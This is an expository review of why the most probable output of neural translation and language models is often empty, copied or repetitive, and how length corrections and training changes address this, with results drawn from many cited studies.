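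This run tests whether a standard length correction repairs the objective well enough to make exact search safe. The correction removes the collapse, raising the exact search score from 27.2 to 36.4. But that is still 0.6 points below ordinary beam search without normalization, and Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that the correction leaves the underlying modelling problem in place. The 0.6-point gap is weak evidence for that conclusion. Normalized beam search scores 36.3, so the shortfall comes with the correction rather than with exact search, and the slightly long output may account for some of it.

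All of these runs cover only the easier sentences. Beam search with width 10 scores 37.0 on this part of the test set and 30.3 on the whole set, while plain exact search scores 27.2 and 2.1. The search probably ran out of time on the long sentences, where the mode is nearly always empty, and we can't tell from this experiment how exact search at the right length would do on them.

Yoshida and colleagues printed the outputs of a similar search, which makes it easier to see what the empty mode conceals. They fixed the exact number of tokens, up to a maximum of 12. For a Chinese headline about a bombing at a Thai tourist site, the results include these:

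| Tokens | Log-probability | Most probable output |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The 12-token output is a good translation, but the empty output is about five times as probable. Yoshida and colleagues report that such outputs are nearly always fluent and relevant if the required length is long enough. The shortest are often fragments. Twelve tokens is short for a news sentence, so this evidence has the same gap as Stahlberg and Byrne's.

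### Below first place

Two models that both have the empty output as their mode could still rank all other outputs completely differently. One might place nine excellent translations just below the empty output, while the other places nine bad ones there. Yan and colleagues therefore extended exact search to find the ten most probable outputs. Their algorithm stores the ten most probable complete outputs found so far and uses the score of the least probable one as the bound. Searching a standard test set took about a day on eight graphics processors.

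In their printed example, an English question about two sets of lights placed close together, the empty output comes first with a log-probability of −9.04. The other nine outputs are German sentences with log-probabilities between −10.13 and −11.39. Two of these stop halfway through the question. The translation with the highest BLEU score comes tenth, with about a tenth of the empty output's probability.

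BLEU is unreliable for single sentences, however. The second and third outputs differ by one letter, in two spellings of the word for "close", but score 20.5 and 7.5. For their main results, Yan and colleagues used COMET, which scores meaning, and compared the model's ranking of its top ten outputs with their ranking by quality. On their scale a perfect ranking scores 100, and by their formula a random ranking of ten outputs averages about 80.4. The standard English–German Transformer scored 80.2, so its probabilities gave essentially no information about which of its top ten translations were better.

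That result overstates the problem, because many of the ten are near-copies that differ little in quality. When Yan and colleagues drew random outputs from the model instead, ranking them by probability matched their quality clearly better than chance. They suggest that the model's probabilities separate good translations from bad ones coarsely, but don't capture finer differences or rank the most probable outputs well. Newer training data improved the average quality of the top ten without improving their order.

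The same study shows why the share of empty modes is a poor measure of a model. Training on the model's own translations of the source sentences cut the share from 64.7% to 0.9%, but the model's ranking of the top ten was still far from right, and its BLEU score with beam search rose by less than a point.

Yan and colleagues also compared the exact top ten outputs with the ten that beam search returns, this time on Chinese–English translation. The beam search outputs were much better on average in every model they tried, but they were no better ordered. Beam search's advantage came from which outputs it found, and in particular from missing bad ones.

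### How search errors hid the fault

For about five years after neural translation took hold, nearly everyone who used it used a narrow beam. With this kind of search, Stahlberg and Byrne's model seemed sound because it scored 30.3 BLEU and never returned an empty translation. But for half the sentences, the model gave the empty translation a higher probability than any other, and the error stayed hidden because the search failed to find that translation.

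Researchers who looked for search errors also missed them. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) had a German–English model rescore the 50 best translations from a stronger system. If the model scored any of them above its own choice, its search had missed a higher-scoring translation. This happened for only 2.5% of sentences on one test, and they concluded that existing search algorithms were sufficient. But the stronger system's list also came from beam search, so it was likely to lack the same outputs, and the method could detect only search errors that another beam had avoided.

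Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They drew 10,000 random translations per sentence from an English–French model and found that a beam of width 5 did about as well as the most probable of them. The beam's output was also much more probable, on average, than the human reference. They concluded that search "works remarkably well". But neither comparison was likely to reveal cases where the most probable output is empty. An output with a log-probability of −9 appears about once in 8,000 draws, and the human references are never empty. By default, they also ranked the beam's candidates by length-normalized score, which heavily penalizes an empty output.

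In 2016, Chorowski and Jaitly published a case where the empty transcript scored best, and in 2018 Murray and Chiang's system returned empty output for more than a third of sentences at beam width 1000. Exact search later showed that the bias toward empty output was in the model at every beam width, including those in common use. Until then, these results had looked like hazards of unusually wide beams.

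Relying on search errors to hide the model's bias towards short output causes practical problems. In a survey, Stahlberg compares correcting a model error with search errors to "fighting fire with fire". Since the best beam width varies from system to system, developers have to tune it again after every major change. Stahlberg also points out that the bias towards short output might cancel real gains from better search. Because a BLEU score measures the model and the search together, an improvement to the search can lower the score.

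### What the mode leaves out

Exact search finds the most probable output, but even that output can be improbable because the model spreads probability over an enormous number of possible translations. In the Thai example, the empty output has a probability of about 1 in 2,700, so translations sampled at random from that model would nearly always contain some text.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how often models generate empty translations when sampled at random. They drew 1,000 translations for each source sentence across six translation directions. Depending on the model and the test set, between 3% and 33% of sentences received at least one empty translation. For those sentences, it appeared an average of 1.2 times in the 1,000 draws. They accept that the empty string may often be the true mode of their models, but those models rarely produce it.

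The 51.8% rate is therefore the share of sentences for which the model gives the empty output a higher probability than any other single output. It doesn't measure how often the model would produce nothing if sampled at random, and it is a poor guide to typical output. As Eikema and Aziz point out, a model's most probable translation can be very short even when its translations have the right length on average.

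## Why short outputs score highly and what length corrections repair

Suppose a crude language model ignores the source and the preceding tokens and gives each token a fixed probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Every output's probability includes the end token's probability once, and each word lowers it further, so the empty output is always the most probable. Riley and Chiang (2022) use this model as an illustration in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* and suggest that neural models may behave a little like it when they respond too weakly to context.

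A neural model can avoid the problem by making the end token very improbable until the translation is complete. Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, work out how improbable it has to be. Take a human translation, cut it off before token $t$ and put the end token there. The full translation outscores the truncated one only if

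$$P(\text{end} \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x) < \prod_{j=t}^{T+1} P(y_j \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of everything that the cut removed. If the tokens have an average log-probability of −0.40, a 20-token translation has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and a 40-token translation about 1 in 9 million. The end token's probability at the first position has to be even lower for the full translation to outscore the empty output. Kulikov and colleagues tested the inequality at every possible cut and found that it failed at 34% to 56% of them in well-trained translation systems, so the fault extends well beyond the empty output.

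### Why training doesn't remove the fault

Shi and colleagues removed every sentence pair with an empty side from their training data, but their models still assigned the highest probability to empty translations. They ask why training doesn't shift that probability to outputs of the right length. Networks can learn to track length, since earlier research found a unit in a translation network that counts source words and then counts down as the output grows.

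Short outputs score highly partly because lowering their probability barely improves the training objective. One German–English model gives the empty output a log-probability of −8.94, a probability of about 0.00013. If the correct first token has a probability of 0.5, moving all of the empty output's probability to it would raise the log-probability of the human translation by only about 0.0003, from a total of around −8. An error with so little effect on the training objective can still determine which output is the mode.

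An experiment by Kulikov and colleagues supports this. They continued training their models with an added penalty for every truncated translation that outscored the full one. The failure rate fell from 34% to 3% in their best case and from 56% to 17% in their worst, while the average log-probability of the human translations hardly changed. Models with and without the fault therefore score about equally well on the ordinary training objective.

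More training on complete outputs helps. Yoshida and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on data in which every prompt has a full response.

### Label smoothing

Shi and colleagues give two explanations of their own, and one of them is label smoothing, a common technique for keeping models from becoming overconfident. Ordinarily, the training target at each position is a probability of 1 for the translator's token and 0 for every other token. With label smoothing at the usual setting of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the target is 0.9 for the translator's token, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary $V$. With $i$ as the translator's token, training minimizes

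$$L = -(1-\epsilon)\log p(i) - \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\epsilon}{|V|-1} \log p(j)$$

The effect on a single token is small, but it adds up over a sentence. These are the results for German–English:

| | Without label smoothing | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference translation, log-probability per token | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| Reference translation of 20 tokens | −8.0 | −10.2 |
| Empty output | −8.94 | −9.41 |
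| Empty outputs at beam width 512 | 43.0% | 52.5% |

Label smoothing slightly lowers the empty output's score, but it lowers the score of a typical 20-token reference much more. As a result, the empty output scores higher than the reference with label smoothing, though it scores lower without it. Dividing the empty output's score by the reference's score per token gives the reference length at which the two scores are equal, about 22 tokens without label smoothing and 18 with it.

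*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) derives the size of the penalty. If a token's true probability is $q$, a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly gives it $0.9q + 0.1/|V|$. For likely tokens the second term is negligible, so smoothing changes each token's log-probability by about $\log 0.9$, or −0.105. In the four translation directions that Shi and colleagues tested, the penalty was 0.10 or 0.11 per token, almost exactly as predicted.

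The second term keeps the end token's probability at the first position, and so the probability of the empty output, from falling below $0.1/|V|$. A translation of $T$ tokens has a probability of at most about $0.9^T$. With a vocabulary of 32,000, any translation longer than 121 tokens therefore scores below the empty output, however good it is. In real models this threshold is much lower, because they assign the end token more than the minimum probability.

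Label smoothing makes the bias worse, but most of the bias remains without it. The table shows 43% empty outputs for the model trained without label smoothing. When Liang and colleagues widened the beam from 4 to 200 on four language pairs, BLEU fell by 1.1 to 5.8 points with label smoothing and by 0.8 to 3.8 points without it.

They also undid the smoothing at translation time by subtracting a small constant from every token's probability, setting negative results to zero and rescaling the rest. For English–Chinese at width 200, subtracting $1/|V|$ raised BLEU from 23.7 to 24.6, and subtracting $100/|V|$ raised it to 26.5. The larger constant, about 0.003, is a thousand times the theoretical value and well above the probability that models usually give an end token at the first position, so it probably works by ruling out the empty output. The score was still three points below the 29.5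 that the same model reached at width 4.

Other studies disagree about how much label smoothing matters. In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) counted how often the empty output had a higher probability than the output of a width-5 beam search. Across six translation directions, the rate was 4% to 23% without label smoothing and 22% to 54% with it. Riley and Chiang, who also trained on fairly small datasets, found that label smoothing had essentially no effect on output length under beam search.

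Both results can be right, because label smoothing can make the empty output the mode without making a moderately wide beam any more likely to find it. Smoothing lowers the scores of long outputs, but it does little to change how tokens rank against each other at a single step, and that ranking decides what a beam keeps.

### One end token for every length

The other explanation from Shi and colleagues is that the model gives the end token too much probability at the first position. No training sentence begins with the end token, but even without label smoothing, their German–English model gives it a log-probability of −8.94 there. The least likely token in the vocabulary gets −27.5, which makes the end token about a hundred million times as probable.

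They trace this to the way the network computes probabilities. At each position $t$ it produces a vector $h_t$ that summarizes the source and the output so far. Each token has a fixed vector of its own, and the end token's probability depends on how well the two match:

$$P(\text{end at } t) \propto \exp(h_t \cdot e_{\text{end}})$$

The same vector $e_{\text{end}}$ has to give the end token a probability near 1 where the sentence should stop and near 0 everywhere else. Every training sentence contains the end token, so the model learns that it is common and assigns it some probability even at positions where it never occurs.

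If this is right, leakage should be greater when the target length is hard to predict from the source length. Shi and colleagues measured this difficulty as a perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely target lengths for a given source length. They then retrained the English–German model on only the sentence pairs whose target length was among the most common for their source length. None of these models used label smoothing.

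| Training data | Perplexity of target length | Log-probability of the empty output | Empty outputs at width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, all pairs | 27.4 | −9.47 | 42.5% |
| English–German, most common 75% of lengths | 12.4 | −11.43 | 20.0% |
| English–German, most common 50% of lengths | 6.9 | −13.26 | 1.0% |
| Japanese–Chinese, all pairs | 12.0 | −12.77 | 2.0% |

The English–German rows fit the prediction well, but filtering by length probably also removes loose and misaligned translations, so length may not be the only thing that changed. Length uncertainty also doesn't explain the whole difference between language pairs, since the Japanese–Chinese data has about the same perplexity as the 75% version of the English–German data but a tenth as many empty outputs.

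Shi and colleagues ran a more direct test in which sentences of different lengths no longer shared an end token. They added 512 end tokens to the vocabulary, one for each target length, so a 7-token sentence ends with the token for length 7. The token for length 0 never occurs in training. At translation time, the search stops only when it produces the end token that matches the current length.

With separate end tokens, the log-probability of the empty German–English output fell from −9.41 to −30.7, about the lowest of any token in the vocabulary. At beam width 512, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. Empty outputs also almost disappeared in the other three translation directions.

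These runs didn't apply label smoothing to the new end tokens, so the experiment changed two things. The change in smoothing can't explain the result, however, because turning label smoothing off entirely had left 43% of the outputs empty. A bigger limitation is that the German–English output was still only 74% as long as the reference. The test set also had just 200 sentences. Kulikov and colleagues note that the study doesn't report how separate end tokens affect translation quality.

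Peters and Martins instead replaced softmax, the function that normally turns a neural model's raw scores into probabilities, with entmax. Entmax can give a token a probability of exactly zero, which softmax never does. Without label smoothing, the empty output then scored higher than the width-5 beam output for fewer than 1% of sentences in all six translation directions, and BLEU at that width was at least as high as with softmax. With label smoothing at 0.1, the problem returned in four of the six directions, though in three of those the rate varied widely between training runs.

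### Local and global margins

A more general explanation starts from the fact that training compares tokens, while the search for the mode compares whole outputs. *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* (Sountsov and Sarawagi, 2016) reports that a system for suggesting chat replies favoured short ones even after training on billions of examples.

Suppose a correct output competes with a wrong one that consists of a single token. The local margin, $m_L$, is the log-probability of the correct first token minus that of the wrong one. The total log-probability of the remaining correct tokens, $m_R$, is always negative. The correct output scores higher only if the global margin, $m_L + m_R$, is above zero.

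In the earlier cat example, "the" has a probability of 0.55 at the first position and the end token has 0.05, which gives a local margin of 2.40. The remaining factors of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.40 have a combined log-probability of −2.53. The global margin is therefore −0.13, so the empty output scores higher even though the correct first token is 11 times as probable as the end token.

With only two possible tokens at the first position, training minimizes

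$$\log(1 + e^{-m_L}) - m_R$$

Once $m_L$ is well above zero, the first term is close to zero, so increasing the margin further has little benefit. Training also uses regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so limits $m_L$. Meanwhile, $m_R$ falls with every added token, so a long enough output has a negative global margin.

Sountsov and Sarawagi tested the argument on artificial data. Each sequence was either a long correct one or a single wrong token. The most probable correct sequence had a probability of 0.54, regardless of its length, and the wrong one had a probability of 0.40. They trained a token-by-token model and a model that gives probabilities to whole sequences directly. Without regularization, both learned the same margin. As regularization increased, the token-by-token model began to score the wrong sequence above the correct one, even though its local margin stayed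 high. At a fixed, moderate level of regularization, it failed on every sequence longer than two tokens.

Models trained on Reddit comments and film subtitles showed the same pattern. In 27% of the Reddit cases and 21% of the subtitle cases where the top prediction was wrong, the model gave the correct token a higher probability at the first position where the two replies differed, but gave the wrong reply a higher probability overall.

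Murray and Chiang describe the difficulty as a budget. The empty output wins if the full translation's log-probability falls below the score of the end token at the first position, so the model has to estimate the log-probability of the whole translation before producing any of it. In their example, a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty output scores −10.1, and the correct translation drops below that by the third step. A narrow beam still returns a full translation because the end token ranks only 622nd at the start.

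One explanation for the high scores of short outputs is "label bias", a known fault of models that read their input one piece at a time. Suppose such a model translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word. After reading "un", it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. When it reads "hélicoptère", it must divide the probability of "a" among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", while "an" can only lead to "autogyro". "An autogyro" ends up with 0.4 and "a helicopter" with 0.36. The probabilities after each word must add up to 1, so the model can't lower its earlier estimate for "an". An end token is the extreme case because nothing can follow it, so its probability is never divided further.

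Eikema and Aziz object that label bias doesn't apply to standard translation models. Label bias in the strict sense is a limit on which distributions a model can represent, and it arises when the model chooses a token before it has the whole input. A standard translation model has the whole source sentence at every step, and the product of its token probabilities can represent any distribution over outputs exactly. Sountsov and Sarawagi had already said the same about their own models.

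The objection is right about the term, and the artificial-data test supports it, since the token-by-token model learned the correct margin without regularization. But Murray and Chiang accept that the whole source is visible. They argue that a model can still misjudge the end token early on and cannot correct the mistake later. Their claim is about what models learn, and Eikema and Aziz allow that token-by-token normalization may affect which solutions training finds.

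Murray and Chiang expected weaker models, trained on less data, to deteriorate more with wider beams. Their results support this only weakly. When the beam widened from 10 to 150, their Russian–English system lost 2.4 BLEU when trained on all the data, 3.6 on half of it and 1.9 on a tenth.

Part of $m_R$ would remain even with perfect training. Many replies to "How are you?" are correct, and a model that represents them all must give each a low probability. Riley and Chiang tested how this affects length by training translation models on source sentences cut to a fraction of their length, which leaves more outputs that could be correct. The more they cut, the more the output length depended on beam size. Outputs were far too long with greedy search and far too short with wide beams. Random samples from the same models had almost the right length throughout.

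### Correcting the score

If short outputs win because they have fewer factors, adjusting the score for length should let better translations win. Let $s(y)$ be the log-probability of an output and $|y|$ its length. Length normalization uses the average per token:

$$s_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{s(y)}{|y|}$$

In the German–English example with label smoothing, the reference now scores −0.51, and the empty output, counting its end token, scores −9.41. Google's translation system used a gentler version that divides by $(5+|y|)^\alpha / (5+1)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is tunable.

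Word reward adds a fixed bonus $\gamma$ for every token, as the older statistical systems did:

$$s_{\text{reward}}(y) = s(y) + \gamma\,|y|$$

With a bonus of $\gamma$ per token, any token with a probability above $e^{-\gamma}$ raises the score. When $\gamma = 0.562$, for example, the threshold is 0.57. A bonus of 0.105 would cancel the penalty from label smoothing.

Yang and colleagues went further and predicted the right length. They trained a small network to estimate, from the model's internal representation of the source, how many target words to expect per source word. Their BP-Norm score combines length normalization with the logarithm of BLEU's brevity penalty $bp$, using the predicted length in place of the reference length:

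$$s_{\text{BP}}(y) = \log bp + \frac{s(y)}{|y|}$$

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the brevity penalty times the geometric mean of the token probabilities. BLEU has the same form but uses the shares of matching word sequences instead of the probabilities.

They compared these scores on Chinese–English news. The results for wide beams are averages over widths 39, 40 and 41.

| Score | Beam width | BLEU | Length ratio |
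|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 5 | 32.88 | 0.87 |
| Length normalization | about 40 | 34.26 | 0.88 |
| Length normalization, later stopping | about 40 | 35.14 | 0.91 |
| Word reward up to the predicted length | about 40 | 36.13 | 0.97 |
| BP-Norm | about 40 | 36.22 | 0.99 |

Length normalization by itself barely lengthened the output. The stopping rule was partly responsible, because the normalized score of an unfinished output can still rise, so a search that stops too early misses better translations. Continuing the search until no unfinished output could outscore the best finished one added 0.9 BLEU.

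BP-Norm's BLEU score also rose slightly with width, from 35.84 at widths near 15 to 36.22 near 40. But almost all of its advantage over length normalization comes from the brevity penalty. Dividing each BLEU score by the penalty implied by its length ratio gives about 39 for length normalization and 37 for BP-Norm. The extra words made the translations more complete but did not make them match the reference more closely. BP-Norm is also modelled on BLEU, so it could be expected to do well on that metric.

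Murray and Chiang provide an independent check because they also measured METEOR. Their Russian–English BLEU scores were:

| Beam width | Log-probability | Length normalization | Word reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| 1000 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

At width 1000, word reward recovers 22 points. METEOR also rises from 12.8 to 31.2, close to its best value of 32.0. Word reward gives the same bonus to good and bad translations of the same length, so the recovery is strong evidence that the collapse in this system was almost entirely due to length. The other three systems gave similar results up to widths of 75 or 200.

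The success of word reward doesn't show why the outputs were short, because a bonus per token would help whether the cause was label smoothing, the shared end token or the large number of good translations. The experiments that changed the models are better evidence of the cause.

### How the corrections are tuned

A bonus that is too small leaves the output short, and one that is too large makes it ramble. Murray and Chiang set it automatically, using about 1,000 sentences with human translations. They translate these sentences, compare the average length of the output $\hat{y}$ with that of the reference $y^*$, and adjust:

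$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \eta\,(|y^*| - |\hat{y}|)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the output is too short, the bonus goes up. The procedure uses the human translations only for their length.

A length bonus tuned for one beam width or language pair doesn't transfer well to another. For Russian–English, the tuned bonus was 0.716 at width 10 and 0.562 at width 1000. It was about 1 for French–English and less than half that for English–French, with the same design and data. Varying the bonus from 0 to 1.2 changed German–English BLEU by more than 5 points. Shi and colleagues complain that rankings in translation competitions still depend heavily on how well each team guesses the best bonus for a hidden test set.

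Plain length normalization has nothing to tune, but BP-Norm needs a length predictor trained on human translations. Yang and colleagues also tuned their word reward on a separate set of sentences with reference translations. BP-Norm and the word reward therefore repair the proxy by adding outside information about what good translations look like. Stahlberg and Byrne object that such corrections have no probabilistic justification and would rather fix the bias in the model.

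### What stays unrepaired

Length corrections can worsen results on short sentences. Sountsov and Sarawagi found that length normalization produced longer chat replies but reduced accuracy on short ones. Murray and Chiang found that both of their corrections slightly lowered quality on the shortest sentences.

Wider beams also bring little benefit once the length is right. In the Russian–English results, the BLEU score with word reward stays within 0.1 from width 10 to 150, then falls by 0.8 by width 1000, although the output is the right length at that width. Tu and colleagues' normalized system lost five points over the same range, again without its output becoming short. Exact search under length normalization came close to beam search but didn't beat it.

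The training penalty from Kulikov and colleagues gave a similar result. At its strongest settings, output length hardly changed as the beam widened, and wide beams did much less damage, though still some. The penalty brought no visible improvement at the narrow widths people normally use.

The decline may be harder to see in newer systems. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested a large language model fine-tuned on 100,000 German–English sentence pairs. Increasing the beam width raised BLEU and had little effect on COMET.

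Length corrections can't help when a bad output has about the right length. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a model that occasionally repeats the source sentence instead of translating it. The copy is about as long as a good translation, so if it scores higher, dividing by length or adding a bonus per token won't remove that advantage.

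## Failures that length does not explain

### Copies of the source sentence

Real translation models sometimes copy the source sentence. Ott and colleagues noticed this when they plotted the log-probability of random translations against their BLEU scores. For one English sentence, a cluster of French translations had extremely high log-probability but extremely low BLEU. These translations were almost perfect copies of the English.

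The same study shows that searching for more probable output can make it worse without making it much shorter. As Ott and colleagues drew more random translations of each sentence and kept the most probable, log-probability kept rising but BLEU eventually fell. BLEU's brevity penalty fell only from 0.975 after 300 draws to 0.966 after 10,000.

The copies come from the training data. Much of it was scraped from the web, and some of the "translations" just repeat the source. Ott and colleagues counted a pair as a copy if the two sides shared at least half of their distinct words, ignoring punctuation and numbers. By that measure, copies made up 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets. In English–French translation, beam search returned copies for 2.6% of sentences at width 1, 2.9% at width 5, 3.2% at width 10 and 3.5% at width 20.

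Copies of the source sentence become more common as the beam widens because only their first few tokens are improbable. The model gives the first word of the source a very low probability as the first word of the translation, about as low as the share of copies in the training data. But after about three copied tokens, it gives further copying a probability close to 1. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first step. If the beam is wide enough to keep it, the copy's score barely falls from then on, while genuine translations lose probability with every token.

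Suppose the first copied token has a probability of 0.015 and the next 20, including the end token, have 0.99 each. The copy's log-probability is then −4.4, with −4.2 from the first token and −0.2 from the rest. A good 20-token translation scores −8.0 at −0.40 per token, the rate in Shi and colleagues' German–English model, so the copy is about 36 times as probable. With these numbers, the copy is more probable for any sentence longer than about 11 tokens, so longer sentences are more vulnerable to copying, as they are to the empty output. Ott and colleagues found the copies even though they used length normalization.

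To test whether source sentences copied into the training data as translations explain the failure, they trained English–German models on a small collection of news commentary that contained no such copies. BLEU rose as the beam widened. They then replaced a fixed share of the translations, chosen at random, with their source sentences and retrained the models. Copies in just 1% of the pairs lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at width 20. Copies in 10% of the pairs more than halved the score at every width except greedy search, which starts a copy only when the copy's first token is the most probable one.

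Ott and colleagues also tried two repairs on a full-sized English–German training set. The first removed the sentence pairs that a model trained on the clean data scored lowest, about a third of the total. The second kept all the training data but discarded any finished translation that overlapped with the source by half or more. Each repair greatly reduced the damage from wide beams, and using both improved on the original system by 0.5 BLEU. The second repair is better evidence about the effect of copies, because filtering the training data also removes other kinds of bad translation.

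Copies may explain less of the decline in English–French. If copies rose from 2.6% to 3.5% of outputs, BLEU would fall by only about 0.4. On 500 test sentences, BLEU fell from 41.6 at beam width 5 to 33.5 at width 200. Copies could account for that whole drop only if they made up about a fifth of the output at width 200. Ott and colleagues conclude only that noise in the training data is at least partly responsible.

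Random samples from the models trained with added copies contained about the right share of copies, if partial copies are included. Searching for the most probable output inflates that share because each source sentence has only one exact copy, while the probability of a good translation is spread across many wordings.

### Improbable first steps

A copied sentence starts with an improbable token and continues with very probable ones. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found this pattern in translation, summarization and image captioning. As they widened the beam, a disproportionate number of outputs had a very improbable token near the start and more probable tokens after it. These outputs tended to score worse than less probable outputs without the pattern.

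They describe the pattern with a term from research on search algorithms. A search discrepancy is a step at which an output departs from the token the model ranks first. Its size is the difference in log-probability between that top token and the one the output contains:

$$\text{gap}_t = \max_{v} \log P(v \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x) - \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Greedy search has a gap of zero at every step. In the earlier cat example, starting with "a" instead of "the" creates a gap of 0.79, starting with "that" creates one of 1.70, and ending the sentence immediately creates one of 2.40. The empty output therefore has a large early gap and then ends, while a copy has a large early gap followed by tokens that are nearly certain. Cohen and Beck argue that the earlier explanations from translation and captioning are special cases of their account.

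Preventing beam search from making large discrepancies eliminated the decline in quality. In the cat example, a limit of 2 would rule out the empty output but leave "a" and "that" available, so a beam of any width would return "the cat sleeps".

This supports their account, though some limit was bound to work. With a limit of zero, every beam width gives the same output as greedy search, so quality can't fall as the beam widens. A useful limit also has to allow a less probable first token when it leads to a better sentence. The limit only changes which outputs the search can reach, and the model still gives the bad ones a high probability.

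Length can still be the main problem even when there are other faults. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) compared beam widths of 5 and 400 in speech recognition and translation and sorted the outputs by what had gone wrong. Outputs that matched the start of the narrow beam's output and then stopped too early were the smallest group, but they contributed most to the loss of quality. With length normalization, these systems showed no decline in quality. This differs from what Ott and colleagues found, possibly in part because the training data had different amounts of noise.

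### Repetition in open-ended text

In translation, the source text largely determines what the output should say. Open-ended generation, such as writing a story or continuing an article, allows a vast number of acceptable outputs. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) found that on such tasks, beam search and similar methods produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop.

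In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1, an open-weight language model, the start of an encyclopedia article about a military officer and ran beam search at width 3. In the continuation, the officer commands the 1st Battalion of a regiment, then the 2nd Battalion the following year, then the 3rd, then the 4th. Each sentence is grammatical and makes the next one easier to predict. Lecture slides from UT Austin on the work of Holtzman and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop.

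The loop scores well for the same reason as the copy. If every token in a repeated ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, another repetition lowers the log-probability by only 0.1, whereas ten tokens of new text with a probability of 0.2 each would lower it by 16. The standard length corrections make this problem worse. Length normalization favors further repetition because each near-certain token raises the average log-probability per token. A fixed bonus per token also favors it.

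Holtzman and colleagues compared the probabilities of tokens in human text and in beam search output. The probabilities vary widely in human text, which mixes predictable words with surprising ones, while the beam search text keeps repeating itself. They concluded that maximizing probability is the wrong goal for open-ended text and proposed nucleus sampling instead. At each step, this method keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, such as 0.9, and picks one at random.

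In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues instead blame training to maximize likelihood, which they found gives too much probability to repetition and common words. They added a penalty that lowers the probability of unwanted repeats, first for single tokens and then for whole sequences. The retrained models repeated themselves less, and human evaluators preferred their beam search output to text from nucleus sampling. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human text, stayed about the same. Kulikov and colleagues' training penalty against short output had worked in much the same way.

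### Human ratings at a fixed length

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how quality changes with log-probability at a fixed length. They gave the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model the first 20 words of a text and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They then chose 100 continuations covering a wide range of log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

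Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. Over 30 tokens, a log-probability of −58 is an average probability of about one in seven per token, far below that of the most probable text the model can produce.

In one of their examples, the prompt complains that a company has changed its phone menu to steer callers towards email. A sensible continuation scores −86, between gibberish at −229 and a continuation that adds a few new words and then repeats the prompt, at −23. Like a copied source sentence, the repetitive continuation has a less predictable opening followed by text already in the model's input.

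The turning point is imprecise because each point on the curve averages just five sentences, and the curve combines different prompts, some of which are easier to continue predictably than others. In a separate check, raters also agreed only weakly about which of two continuations was better. The curve's general shape is more convincing than the exact turning point, since the examples beyond it are plainly bad.

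Zhang and colleagues explicitly treat likelihood as a proxy for quality that is good over much of its range, but they warn against simply maximizing it. They attribute the low quality of random samples to training, which ensures that good text gets high probability but not that probable text is good. They didn't investigate the cause of the trap. The data-cleaning remedy for copies would require vetting every training example, and they doubt that anyone could do this for the huge datasets behind modern language models.

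They also tried to use the proxy only where it seemed reliable. With $p(y)$ for the model's probability of a continuation $y$ and $\alpha$ for the turning point, they defined

$$\hat{Q}(y) = \begin{cases} \log p(y) & \text{if } \log p(y) < \alpha \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Selective sampling draws a complete continuation at random, rejects it if it scores above the cutoff, and otherwise accepts it with a chance that increases with its probability. It therefore favours probable text but never returns text beyond the turning point.

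It did worse than every other method tested. The comparison used 48 prompts, nearly 10,000 continuations and more than 38,000 paired ratings, and it included nucleus sampling and two other methods that choose one token at a time. Those three performed about equally well when they produced very varied text, but nucleus sampling did best when the text was less varied.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a single cutoff doesn't suit every prompt. They estimate that less than 0.5% of the model's total probability lies above the cutoff, but for some prompts the cutoff removed nearly half the samples, including the better ones.

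Total log-probability may also miss something that people care about. In a test of this, raters compared continuations that had the same log-probability but came from different sampling methods. They clearly preferred those from temperature sampling, which shifts each choice towards the more probable tokens, over random samples from the unmodified model. The difference was less clear for the other methods. Log-probability can therefore be an incomplete guide to quality even below the point where increasing it starts to make text worse, so excluding the highest values doesn't make it a good objective.

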